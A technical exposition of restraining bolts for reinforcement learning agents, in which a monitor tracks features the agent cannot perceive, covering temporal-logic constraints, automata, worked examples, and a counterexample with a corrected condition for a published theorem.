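# When learning agents can satisfy constraints over features they cannot observe

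## An agent and a monitor that see different features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers usually let the agent perceive everything its reward depends on, but sometimes they cannot or would rather not. For example, someone may build a robot with the sensors its task needs, and someone else may impose a rule about things those sensors do not detect. A robot that serves drinks at a party may have to keep alcohol away from minors even though it cannot tell how old anyone is. An external monitor that can tell may watch the robot and reward it for following the rule. How well the robot can then follow the rule depends on how its sensors relate to the monitor's.

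### Decision processes, policies and learning

The usual model of such a learner is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to every transition. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. For the party robot, a state might list where the robot, the drinks, the snacks and the guests are, and the actions are moving, picking up an item and handing one over.

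A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current input, while other policies may use the whole history. The value of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ ≤ 1 makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a high-value policy knowing only the lists of states and actions at the start, so it has to sample transitions and rewards by acting. With discounting, every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is memoryless and uses no randomness. This result applies when the agent perceives the full state, which the party robot does not.

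### One world, two sets of features

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues formalized this situation in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019). The name comes from Star Wars, where owners fit a restraining bolt to a droid to limit what it does.

Let w be the complete state of the world. A feature is a function that takes w and returns a value, such as a number, an item from a list, or true or false. The agent perceives some of these features, called the agent features, s. Only the monitor sees the fluents, ℓ, which are features that return true or false. The word "fluent" comes from logics of action, where it means a property that can change over time. In the party example, s contains the robot's position and the locations of items and people, while ℓ covers each guest's identity, age and items received.

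As the world runs through w₁, …, wₙ, it produces two sequences, s₁, …, sₙ and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ. The robot's task reward depends on the first and the rule depends on the second. The two sets of features don't overlap, but they can still carry information about each other because both come from the same w. For example, a guest's location at a party indicates the guest's age if all the children sit at one table, but not if people sit where they like. De Giacomo and colleagues assume only that the next s and ℓ have some joint probability distribution given the current s, ℓ and action. They regard this as a loose assumption, since a modeller can always enlarge ℓ until it holds, and nobody has to write the distribution down.

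### The rule as a formula and as an automaton

The constraint is a formula about the sequence of fluents, written in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). LTLf adds two operators to ordinary true-or-false logic. "Next" refers to the following step, and "until" requires one condition to hold up to the step where another does. These operators can be used to define "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on building such logic into neural networks, recommends LTLf for planning over a limited horizon, especially for goals and safety constraints.

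Take two fluents. The fluent *alcohol* is true when the robot has just handed over an alcoholic drink, and *minor* is true when the person who received the item is under age. "Never serve alcohol to a minor" then becomes

□ ¬(alcohol ∧ minor)

which reads: at every step, it is not the case that both are true. A richer language, linear dynamic logic on finite traces or LDLf, builds formulas around regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. In LDLf the same rule is [true*; (alcohol ∧ minor)] ff. After any number of steps followed by a step with both fluents true, the formula *ff* must hold; since *ff* never holds, no such step may occur. LDLf can also state things that LTLf cannot, for instance that the number of deliveries over the evening is even.

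For every formula in either language there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. Such an automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence one step at a time and changes state according to a fixed table. Building one by hand for the alcohol rule takes a moment's thought about what a monitor has to remember. It need not remember who drank what, only whether the forbidden combination has ever occurred, so two states are enough:

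| Automaton state (q) | Next state if *alcohol* and *minor* are both true | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| no violation yet (start, accepting) | violated | no violation yet |
| violated (not accepting) | violated | violated |

Suppose the robot serves wine to an adult, juice to a child, beer to the same child and finally water to an adult. The automaton is in the state "no violation yet" after each of the first two deliveries and "violated" after each of the last two, because serving the water does not undo the violation.

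*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four verdicts on a run in progress: temporarily true, temporarily false, permanently true and permanently false. "No violation yet" is temporarily true, because the rule holds so far but some continuation would break it. "Violated" is permanently false, because nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule, and an automaton state with this verdict is a failure state. Rules like this one are safety formulas, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as formulas whose every violation has a finite witness, an opening stretch of the run that is enough to establish the violation. The automaton in that paper accepts these bad openings instead of the good runs, so for the alcohol rule it has the same two states with the accepting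 label moved to the other one.

Other rules need more states. The full party rule of 2019 was to serve exactly one drink and one snack to every person, and no alcohol to minors. If the fluents record each hand-over, an automaton for this rule must track whether each guest has received a drink and a snack. Each guest has four possible combinations, so two guests need 4 × 4 = 16 states, plus one failure state for serving a second helping or giving alcohol to a minor. The rule is temporarily false at the start of a run and becomes temporarily true once everyone has one of each. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

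### What the bolt reads, sends and hides

A restraining bolt consists of a set of fluents and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each a formula and the reward for satisfying it. One step of the combined system goes as follows. The agent has s and q as its input and chooses an action a, and the world moves from w to w′. The agent's sensors extract s′ from w′ while the bolt's sensors extract ℓ′. The bolt feeds ℓ′ to its automaton, which moves from q to q′. Then the bolt sends the agent q′ together with the reward rᵢ for every formula whose automaton is now in an accepting state. The agent's total reward for the step is

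R = R_task(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over the formulas that the run so far satisfies.

The fluents, the formulas and the transition probabilities all stay hidden from the agent. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a short restatement by the same group, says that the robot's designer has to add only one variable, such as an integer, to hold an encoding of q, and that this works for any bolt. The bolt contains no model of the world's dynamics or of the agent. Its designer needs to know only the order of magnitude of the task rewards, to scale the bolt's own. To the agent, this looks like an ordinary decision problem over s and q, and the main theorem of the 2019 paper reduces the original problem to that one.

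Read literally, the sum gives a reward after every step that ends in an accepting state. For the alcohol rule, that is every step before the first violation, so a robot could earn more by taking longer. De Giacomo and colleagues include a special fluent, *Done*, that marks the end of an episode, and a formula can delay the reward until then by requiring *Done*. For the alcohol rule, this adds a third state, "finished without violation", which is the only one that gives a reward. In a later variant, the normative restraining bolt, the formulas describe violations and carry negative rewards. As *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) explains, this removes the incentive to prolong a run to collect more rewards for compliance. The fluents in that variant are labels computed from the state and action of the agent's own decision process, so it lacks the hidden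 features of the 2019 setting.

De Giacomo and colleagues give mostly engineering reasons for keeping the features apart instead of giving the robot a camera and an age estimator. Because neither the agent's design nor the bolt's contains the other's representation, the same agent can learn under different bolts, and the same bolt can restrain different agents. The agent can also be simpler, since a mobile platform can lack certain sensors and perception routines and still follow a rule that it cannot express. In the party example, a face-analysis service could sit inside the bolt. The separation also has a theoretical advantage. Classical knowledge representation would require someone to write down how the robot's features relate to the fluents, whereas in reinforcement learning the world, or a simulator of it, makes the connection each time the agent acts.

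The robot can be trained without a model of how its actions affect the fluents, but according to the same paper, proving that the trained robot obeys the constraints requires one. The proof then uses model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks the model's possible runs.

### Three meanings of "satisfy"

A policy can satisfy a constraint in several senses, and the differences matter more when part of the world is hidden. The strictest is sure satisfaction, in which every possible run under the policy satisfies the constraint. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as ignoring the probabilities and treating the environment as an adversary. Almost-sure satisfaction, or satisfaction with probability 1, is weaker because it allows violating runs as long as their total probability is zero.

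Satisfying a goal with probability 1 can differ from satisfying it surely when the goal has no deadline. Suppose a robot's grip fails half the time and it must eventually deliver a glass. If it keeps trying, it succeeds with probability 1, but not surely, because an endless run of failures remains possible. For the alcohol rule, the two are equivalent. A violation shows up after finitely many steps, and any finite run that can happen has positive probability, so a policy that can break the rule does so with positive probability.

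The third meaning is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy achieves, where a policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that a run under it satisfies the constraint. Strictly, this is a supremum, because policies may approach the best value without reaching it; *The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses "limit-sure" for the case where the supremum is 1. The definitions in both papers let the policy depend on the full state, but the party robot's policy can use only s and q, which can make the highest probability much lower. For example, suppose one adult and one minor sit in randomly assigned seats, and the constraint is that the adult must get wine and the minor must not. A policy that could read the fluents would always succeed. The robot has to guess where to take the first glass of wine, because nothing it receives before then depends on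 who sits where, so its highest achievable satisfaction probability is one half.

De Giacomo and colleagues claim that the agent can learn to conform "as much as possible" to the bolt's specifications. They formally define a solution as a policy that maximises the expected cumulative reward from the task and the bolt together. This is closest to the last of the three meanings, but matches it only under some conditions. Suppose the bolt gives a reward of r once, at the end of an evening without violation, each delivery gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. A robot that serves only juice makes 8 deliveries and always keeps the rule, so its total reward is 8 + r. A robot that also serves wine makes 12 deliveries and keeps the rule with probability 0.7, so its expected reward is 12 + 0.7r. At r = 10 the second robot's expected reward is 19 and the first robot's is 18, so the better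 policy under this definition breaks the rule on three evenings out of ten. The first robot's reward is higher only when r exceeds about 13.3. With finitely many policies, a large enough r always makes the policy with the highest expected reward also the most compliant, but someone has to find that r. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* notes that the rewards in the original bolt are chosen by hand.

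The 2019 paper is slightly inconsistent about whether the agent will satisfy the bolt's specifications. Its description of the implementation says that the learned policy generally satisfies them after enough training, but its conclusion disclaims any guarantee of hard satisfaction, during or after training, because a bolt may require something the agent cannot do ("You can't teach pigs to fly"). The conclusion is safer to rely on, because the bolt's designer may choose any fluents and any formula over them, and nothing checks whether the agent's features are sufficient to satisfy the formula.

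Whether the agent can satisfy a constraint therefore depends on both the world and the constraint. The alcohol rule alone is easy, because a robot that serves only juice always satisfies it, whatever it perceives. If the robot must also serve wine to every adult, the seating matters. When the children always have their own table, the guests' locations are enough. If the children merely happened to sit by the window during training, a policy that keeps wine away from the window works in training but can fail when they sit elsewhere. With seats assigned at random, no amount of training helps. The general question is when an agent that perceives only s and q can reliably satisfy a constraint on ℓ, when it does so only by accident, and when no policy could.

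## Proofs that the agent needs the automaton state

The restraining bolt sends the agent the automaton state q as well as rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues say the agent needs q because without it, the agent could not act differently at different stages of the constraint. This is true of an agent with a memoryless policy. An agent that remembers its own past can sometimes work out the stage for itself, but not when the stage depends on fluents it never perceives. The automaton state therefore stores part of the agent's past and also carries information about the fluents. Two small tasks show these functions separately.

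### Memory: two visits in the right order

Three cells, A, M and B, lie in a row. The agent starts in M and moves one cell left or right at a time, and the constraint is to visit A and then B within three moves. The agent's only feature s is the cell it is in. The fluents are *at A* and *at B*, so the bolt receives no information that the agent does not.

Only the sequence left, right, right satisfies the constraint. It takes the agent through M twice, and the agent must go left the first time and right the second. A memoryless policy on s has to treat both occasions alike. Suppose the policy goes left from M with probability x and turns back at either end of the row. It succeeds if it goes left on the first occasion and right on the second, so its satisfaction probability is

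x(1 − x) = ¼ − (x − ½)²,

which is at most 0.25. Without randomness, x is 0 or 1 and the policy always fails. Longer tasks make this worse. If the agent must visit A and then B k times over, within 4k − 1 moves, it leaves M 2k times, half of them to the left, and no memoryless policy succeeds with probability above (¼)ᵏ. For k = 3 that is 1 in 64.

The automaton for the original task has three states: "A not visited", "A visited" and "done". An agent that receives q goes left from M in "A not visited" and right from M in "A visited", and always succeeds.

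Here the agent could have recorded everything in q itself. One bit for whether it has been in A would be enough, and so would a count of its moves. Without the deadline, the memoryless policy with x = ½ would still eventually visit A and then B with probability 1, but it would take 7 moves on average instead of 3. Lack of memory therefore causes failure here only because there is a deadline.

### Why the automaton state is enough memory for the reward

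The general argument is older than restraining bolts. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), studied rewards that depend on history, such as one a robot earns for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. Such a reward is non-Markovian, because the current state shows that the robot has just delivered coffee but does not determine whether the reward is due. Standard methods for finding good policies assume that the current state does determine the reward. Without that assumption, one would have to search through policies that map whole histories to actions, which takes a great deal of computation. Bacchus and colleagues instead attached a label to each state that summarises the relevant part of the history. For the coffee robot, the label only has to record whether someone asked for coffee earlier. They wrote the rewards as formulas in a temporal logic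 about the past and gave an algorithm that works out the labels.

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, used the states of a formula's automaton as the labels. Their construction combines a decision process with states s and the automaton for a formula φ that pays a reward r. The states of the combined process, called the product, are pairs (q, s). When the agent takes action a, the world moves from s to s′ with its usual probability, and the automaton makes the one move that its table prescribes:

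Tr′((q, s), a, (q′, s′)) = Tr(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives r whenever this move ends in an accepting state. If there are several formulas, each has its own automaton, the state becomes (q₁, …, qₘ, s), and the agent receives the sum of the rewards.

This makes the reward Markovian because the run so far satisfies φ exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state, which the current pair determines. The automaton is deterministic, so it adds no randomness, and each run of the original process corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability and rewards. Any policy for the product therefore gives a history-based policy for the original process with the same expected reward. The history-based policy runs the automaton along the history and takes the action that the product policy assigns to the resulting pair. An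 optimal policy for the product thus gives an optimal policy for the original process. Brafman and colleagues also prove that if each formula's automaton has as few states as possible, the product does too, so the added memory is no larger than necessary.

In the three-cell task there are nine pairs. Four of them can occur before the task is over, and a fifth marks its end:

| Cell | Automaton state | Best move |
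|---|---|---|
| M | A not visited | left |
| B | A not visited | left |
| A | A visited | right |
| M | A visited | right |
| B | done | none, the task is over |

M now appears in two pairs, each with a different best move. A memoryless policy on the pairs can therefore choose the best move each time, which a memoryless policy on the cells could not.

Both papers assume that the agent perceives everything the automaton reads. Bacchus and colleagues say that the agent always knows its state, and the formulas of Brafman and colleagues are about features of s. So q is a function of the agent's own history and serves only as memory. An agent can also learn in this setting without being told what the reward depends on. Gaon and Brafman (2019) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that some of their algorithms converge to an optimal policy in the limit.

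### How badly memoryless policies can do

An agent that perceives only part of the state faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each state produces an observation and different states can produce the same one. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), measured how much reward an agent loses by having no memory, using an example with two identical-looking states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other.

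| Policy | Total discounted reward | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that perceives the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternate the two actions (worst case) | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Choose each action with probability ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the same action (best case) | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The best memoryless policy here is random, so the guarantee of a deterministic optimal policy no longer holds when states look alike. A policy that alternates between actions needs only one bit of memory, to record the last action, and recovers almost all of the reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gaps between these policies can be arbitrarily large. In this example the gaps grow only because the reward R grows, so the result shows that large losses are possible but not how large they typically are. The repeated three-cell task shows the same thing without scaling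 any rewards, since the best satisfaction probability without the automaton state q falls towards zero, while an agent that has q always succeeds.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The paper also reports that, in practice, memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, and that learning methods oriented towards the total reward of a run often find good ones. Q-learning, which updates its estimate for an action from the estimate for the next input, often does poorly.

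Singh and colleagues prove that if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, Q-learning converges, but to values that average over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent was in each while exploring. In the three-cell task, the learned value of going right from M would therefore mix the cases where the agent had already visited A with those where it had not, and would depend on how the agent explored.

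An agent can sometimes avoid the inputs that cause the trouble. McCallum (1994) describes an algorithm by Whitehead that gives any input with inconsistent rewards such a low value that the policy never returns to it. The party robot that serves only juice does something similar. The agent in the three-cell task cannot do this, because every route from A to B passes through M.

### Information: a door that the agent cannot see

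In the second task, a door starts closed and opens with probability ½ at each knock. Once open, it stays open. The agent can knock or try to enter, but it cannot perceive whether the door is open. The constraint is that the agent must enter, but only once the door is open. It can knock any number of times.

The fluents are *open* and *enter*, where *enter* is true when the agent has just tried to go in. As a formula, the constraint is

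(¬enter U open) ∧ ◇enter,

which requires that there be no attempt to enter before the door is open, and that an attempt come eventually. Its automaton has four states:

| Automaton state | *open* false, *enter* false | *open* false, *enter* true | *open* true, *enter* false | *open* true, *enter* true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed (start) | closed | failed | opened | entered |
| opened | opened | entered | opened | entered |
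| entered (accepting) | entered | entered | entered | entered |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Some entries, such as an open door closing again, cannot occur in this world, but the automaton is built from the formula alone, so it needs an entry for every combination. When a knock opens the door, the automaton moves from "closed" to "opened", and the bolt sends the agent the new state. The agent's own history doesn't record this event, because the agent observes the same thing whether or not a knock opens the door.

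The table below compares what the agent can achieve with different inputs.

| Input | Policy | Satisfaction probability | Average number of knocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| s only | at each step, enter with probability 0.1, otherwise knock | 0.818 | 9 |
| s and a count of knocks | knock 3 times, then enter | 0.875 | 3 |
| s and a count of knocks | knock 9 times, then enter | 0.998 | 9 |
| s and q | knock until q changes, then enter | 1 | 2 |

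Memory helps, since counting nine knocks is much safer than knocking nine times on average. But an agent that enters after n knocks still fails with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so its satisfaction probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. The agent with q satisfies the constraint with probability 1 and never tries a closed door. If the agents may knock at most three times, both get in with probability 0.875. In the remaining runs, the agent without q breaks the rule, while the agent with q stays outside.

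The choice of formula matters here. The constraint could also have been written as □(enter → open) ∧ ◇enter, meaning that the door is open at every attempt to enter and that an attempt eventually happens. In this world, exactly the same runs satisfy both formulas. But the automaton for the second formula stays in its starting state when the door opens, because it checks *open* only when the agent tries to enter. An agent with that restraining bolt would therefore do no better than one that counts its knocks.

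### When the agent's own memory can replace q

De Giacomo and colleagues define a policy as a function of the history of both s and q, written (Q × S)* → A. They point out that the agent could in principle store all its past observations of s but would still not see the fluents.

In the three-cell task, a policy on the history of s alone would do just as well, because that history determines q. But q can also carry information that the history of s lacks. Suppose the agent must knock exactly once, then enter if the door opened and walk away if it did not, and the automaton has a separate state for each outcome. A policy on the history of s can only guess whether the door opened, so it succeeds with probability ½, while a policy on s and q always succeeds.

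A recurrent neural network could take the place of q only if the agent's history determines q. Such a network keeps an internal vector of numbers and updates it at every step from the new input, so it can store a summary of everything the agent has perceived and done. If the fluents can be computed from the agent's features and actions, the history determines q, and a network with enough capacity could in principle track it, though it would have to learn to do so. McCallum points out that an agent with some internal state can fail in the same way as one with none if that state is too small to distinguish the situations that matter. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (1998), call methods that estimate the hidden state from memory "notoriously expensive". The bolt tracks q itself and sends the agent only the result, so the agent doesn't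 have to learn to track it.

If the fluents cannot be computed from the agent's features and actions, a recurrent network can at best estimate the probability of each automaton state. After three knocks, the estimated probability of "opened" is 0.875, and more training does not improve this estimate because the network never receives the missing information.

Rewards may be an exception. The implementation by De Giacomo and colleagues gives part of a formula's reward early, as the automaton advances, to speed up learning. If the bolt did this for the door, and the network received each reward as an input, the network could infer from the reward that the door had opened. The policy would then depend on rewards continuing after training, so the bolt would still be sending the information, but through the reward.

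### News that comes with the violation

The automaton state helps in the door task because the door opens before the agent has to act on it. This benefit is limited, though, because the agent always receives q′ after it acts. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the agent "cannot anticipate the effect of an action" before executing it, since the transition probabilities are hidden. Through training, the agent can learn what usually follows from a given s and q, but not which of several possible outcomes will occur this time.

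The 2018 product is slower by one more step because its automaton reads the state the agent is leaving, whereas the bolt's automaton reads the configuration the agent has just reached. The delay is harmless when the agent fully observes s, but at the door it would make the agent knock once more than necessary.

When the constraint is a prohibition, the agent may learn the hidden feature from the automaton state only once it has violated the constraint. Under the alcohol rule, q is "no violation yet" while the robot carries a beer towards a guest, whether the guest is an adult or a child. If the guest is a child, the next state is "violated", and the robot learns the guest's age too late to satisfy the constraint.

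Information that arrives after the agent acts is still useful if the constraint tolerates a mistake. In the example of the adult and the minor in randomly assigned seats, suppose that the adult must now get two glasses of wine and the minor at most one. The robot takes the first glass to either seat. The automaton has to count each guest's glasses, so the new q shows who received the first one. A robot that remembers which seat it tried can then take the remaining wine to the adult, and always succeeds. Without q, it would have to guess and would succeed half the time.

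The bolt's designer can also try to inform the robot earlier. Suppose the robot greets each guest just before serving them, and the bolt can recognise a minor at the greeting. The designer can then replace the alcohol rule with "after greeting a minor, the next item handed over must not be alcoholic". This rule's automaton needs an additional state, "minor greeted", which the robot receives before it chooses a drink. This works only if such an earlier event occurs and the bolt's sensors can detect it.

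## Proofs of when features and automaton state are enough

The greeting rule works because the automaton state changes before the robot has to choose a drink. De Giacomo and colleagues make a much more general claim in Theorem 6, the main theorem of their 2019 paper. They conclude that, for every restraining bolt and every world that fits their model, a policy on the current q and s is as good as any policy the agent could follow. The theorem is false as stated, but its conclusion holds under a condition that the paper doesn't state, and in some worlds it holds even without that condition.

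### The theorem and its proof

The original problem is to find the best policy among those that map histories of q and s to actions, (Q × S)* → A. According to Theorem 6, an agent can solve this problem by using reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy for a smaller decision process, M_q, whose states are the pairs (q, s).

The proof has three steps. Lemma 4 adds the fluents to the state, which becomes (s, ℓ), and allows policies to depend on ℓ only through q. Lemma 5 applies the product construction, which adds q and gives a decision process M′ with states (q, s, ℓ) and Markovian rewards. Here the paper also narrows the search from policies on the history of q and s to memoryless policies Q × S → A, which it says loses no generality.

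The last step removes ℓ from the state. To justify this, the proof tries to show that the value of a state (q, s, ℓ) under an optimal policy is the same for every ℓ. It starts from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) · [R(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′)], summed over q′, s′ and ℓ′.

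Here a is the action that the policy chooses. The reward R does not depend on the fluents except through q′, so on the right-hand side the current ℓ appears only in the probability P. The paper observes that one can compute q′ from q and ℓ′ without knowing ℓ, and infers that

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a).

If this were true, ℓ would disappear from the right-hand side, so the value would not depend on ℓ, and summing the probabilities over ℓ′ would give the Bellman equation of M_q.

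The observation is correct, but the equation doesn't follow from it. The probability on the left is a product of two factors:

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) × (1 if ℓ′ moves the automaton from q to q′, otherwise 0).

The observation shows that the second factor does not contain ℓ. The first factor still does, because the paper's transition function gives the next s and ℓ from the current s, ℓ and action. When a fluent describes something that lasts, ℓ′ depends on ℓ. For example, a guest who is a minor now will still be a minor one step later.

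### A counterexample: the door sign

The following counterexample is derived from the paper's definitions and does not come from the published literature. A robot starts at a fixed point, passes a door and arrives at a table where one guest sits. A sign on the door shows whether the guest is a minor, which has probability 0.3. The table looks the same to the robot either way. Both of the robot's actions move it forward until it reaches the table, where one serves juice and the other serves beer. The constraint is to serve juice to a minor and beer to an adult.

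The agent's feature s is the robot's location, together with the text of the sign while the sign is in view. The fluents are *minor*, *juice* and *beer*, where the last two are true when the robot has just served that drink. The constraint is

¬(juice ∨ beer) U ((juice ∧ minor) ∨ (beer ∧ ¬minor)),

which means that the robot serves nothing until it serves the right drink. The minimal automaton has three states: "waiting", "correct" and "wrong". It stays in "waiting" until the robot serves something, because before that the formula makes no demand that depends on the guest's age.

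| Step | Agent features (s) | Fluent *minor* | Automaton state (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | false, no guest yet | waiting |
| 1 | door, sign "minor" or sign "adult" | true with probability 0.3 | waiting |
| 2 | table | unchanged | waiting |
| 3 | finished | unchanged | correct or wrong |

This world meets all of the paper's assumptions. The start is fixed, and the next s and ℓ depend only on the current s, ℓ and action. The robot's own process is also a Markov decision process over s, because the start leads to one of the two signs with fixed probabilities, both signs lead to the table, and the table leads to the end.

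Let the bolt give a reward of 1 for reaching "correct", with no task reward and no discounting, so that the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability. A policy that remembers the sign serves the right drink every time, and its satisfaction probability is 1. A policy on the current q and s receives the input ("waiting", table) whoever the guest is. If it serves beer with probability p, it succeeds with probability

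0.7p + 0.3(1 − p),

which is at most 0.7, when p = 1. The policy that Theorem 6 recommends therefore fails on three evenings out of ten, although an allowed policy never fails.

The equation in the proof fails for the robot serving a guest. When the robot serves juice, the probability of arriving at "correct" with *minor* and *juice* both true is 1 if the guest is a minor, 0 if the guest is an adult, and 0.3 without information about ℓ. The equation requires these three probabilities to be equal.

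The first false claim comes earlier, in Lemma 5. The product construction proves that some memoryless policy on (q, s, ℓ) is as good as any policy on the history of s and ℓ. In this world, that policy is "serve juice if *minor* is true, otherwise beer". But Lemma 5 requires that some memoryless policy on (q, s) be as good as any policy on the history of q and s. No such policy exists here, because the text of the sign is in the history but is no longer in the current s and never entered q. The general theorem that memoryless policies suffice applies to agents that perceive the full state, and the full state of M′ includes ℓ.

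### A second failure: the two shelves

In the door-sign world, an agent that learns on M_q at least finds the best memoryless policy, which is to serve beer. The last step of the proof can also fail in a world where Lemma 5 causes no trouble, and then the learned policy can be much worse. The example of this is also an original derivation.

A robot takes a sealed carton from the left or the right shelf and brings it to a child. The left shelf is closer and gives a task reward of 0.1, but its cartons contain wine. The right shelf gives no task reward, and its cartons contain juice. The cartons look alike to the robot, and at the table it can only hand over the carton it took. The bolt requires the first item the robot hands over to be non-alcoholic, and it gives a reward of 1 for satisfying this. Its automaton again stays in "waiting" until the robot hands something over.

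The best policy is to take the right carton, which gives a total reward of 1 and always satisfies the constraint, while the left carton gives 0.1 and always violates it. This policy needs no memory, because the robot chooses at the start, where nothing is hidden.

Q-learning chooses the left carton because it values each choice using its estimate for the next input, which is ("waiting", table) for both cartons. If the robot takes the left carton on a fraction x of its training runs, the estimated value of the table is 1 − x. The estimate for the left shelf is then 0.1 + (1 − x), and the estimate for the right shelf is 1 − x. The left estimate is always 0.1 higher, so no amount of training or exploration corrects the error.

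This happens because M_q is not a well-defined decision process in this world. Removing ℓ from M′ requires averaging over the current ℓ, with weights that depend on how the robot came to the table. Handing over the carton leads to "correct" with probability 1 under a policy that takes the right carton and with probability 0 under the other policy, so no single transition function on (q, s) describes both.

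A learning method that uses the total reward of each run avoids this mistake because it compares 1 with 0.1 directly. De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents with n-step Sarsa, which adds up the actual rewards over n steps before relying on an estimate, and they set n to 100. Their agents would therefore have learned to choose the right shelf, but for a reason outside the theorem.

### The condition under which the theorem holds

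Suppose that the agent has the input (q, s) and takes action a. The independence condition is that the next q and s have the same joint distribution whatever the hidden fluents are. In symbols, for every ℓ that can occur together with q and s,

Σ P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) = p(q′, s′ | q, s, a),

where the sum is over all ℓ′ that move the automaton from q to q′. The left-hand side contains ℓ and the right-hand side does not. In the theory of Markov chains, states that one can merge in this way are called lumpable.

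If the condition holds, M_q is a Markov decision process with the transition function p. Every optimal memoryless policy for M_q then has the highest expected reward of all policies, including those that depend on the full history and the fluents.

The proof works backwards from the end of a run. Assume either that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, or that γ is 1 and every run reaches a final configuration within some fixed number of steps. Let V_k(q, s, ℓ) be the highest expected reward over the next k steps for a policy that can read everything. V_0 is 0 everywhere, so it does not depend on ℓ. Suppose that V_k does not depend on ℓ either. Then

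V_{k+1}(q, s, ℓ) = max over a of Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) · [R(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ V_k(q′, s′)].

The expression in brackets is the same for all ℓ′ that lead to the same q′ and s′, so one can add up the probabilities of those ℓ′ first. By the condition, their sum is p(q′, s′ | q, s, a), so

V_{k+1}(q, s, ℓ) = max over a of Σ p(q′, s′ | q, s, a) · [R(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ V_k(q′, s′)],

and the right-hand side no longer contains ℓ. By induction, no V_k depends on ℓ, and neither does the optimal value that V_k approaches as k grows. That value satisfies the Bellman equation of M_q, so an action that is best in M_q is also best in M′ for every ℓ. A policy that always takes such an action is optimal in M′, where policies may read everything.

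The result also applies to the probability of satisfying the constraint. If the task reward is 0 and the bolt gives a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the constraint, the expected reward equals this probability. Under the independence condition, some policy on (q, s) therefore satisfies the constraint with the highest probability that any policy could achieve, even one that reads ℓ. The condition guarantees that hiding the fluents does not lower this highest probability, but it can still be below 1, for instance when the robot's grip sometimes fails.

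A weaker condition is enough for sure satisfaction, because probabilities don't matter. The set of possible next pairs (q′, s′) only has to be the same for every ℓ. The induction then tracks the pairs from which some action leads only to pairs where satisfaction is still certain.

The independence condition requires much less than the equation in the 2019 proof. The equation requires each ℓ′ to have the same probability whatever ℓ is, so it fails for any lasting hidden property. For example, suppose the bolt also recorded the guest's hair colour. The colour now predicts the colour later, so the equation would fail. The independence condition would still hold, because hair colour affects neither s nor q.

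Enlarging ℓ makes it easy to meet the paper's assumption about the transition function but does not help with the independence condition, because the agent cannot perceive the added properties either.

The condition can also hold approximately. Suppose that runs last at most N steps and that, for each q, s and a, the true probability of any set of next pairs differs from its probability under a single distribution p by at most ε, whatever ℓ is. Then each step of the induction adds an error of at most ε, and a policy that is optimal under p has a satisfaction probability within 2Nε of the best possible. For N = 20 and ε = 0.001 the loss is at most 0.04, but for ε = 0.05 the bound is 2, which is useless. Small dependencies on hidden fluents therefore cause little loss over short runs, but this argument gives no assurance over long ones.

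### From harmless to harmful hidden fluents

The independence condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it helps to order the possible cases by how much the hidden fluents matter. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) provide a scale for this in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, where they asked when one can merge states of a decision process without losing the optimal policy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes their list of earlier proposals as exhaustive.

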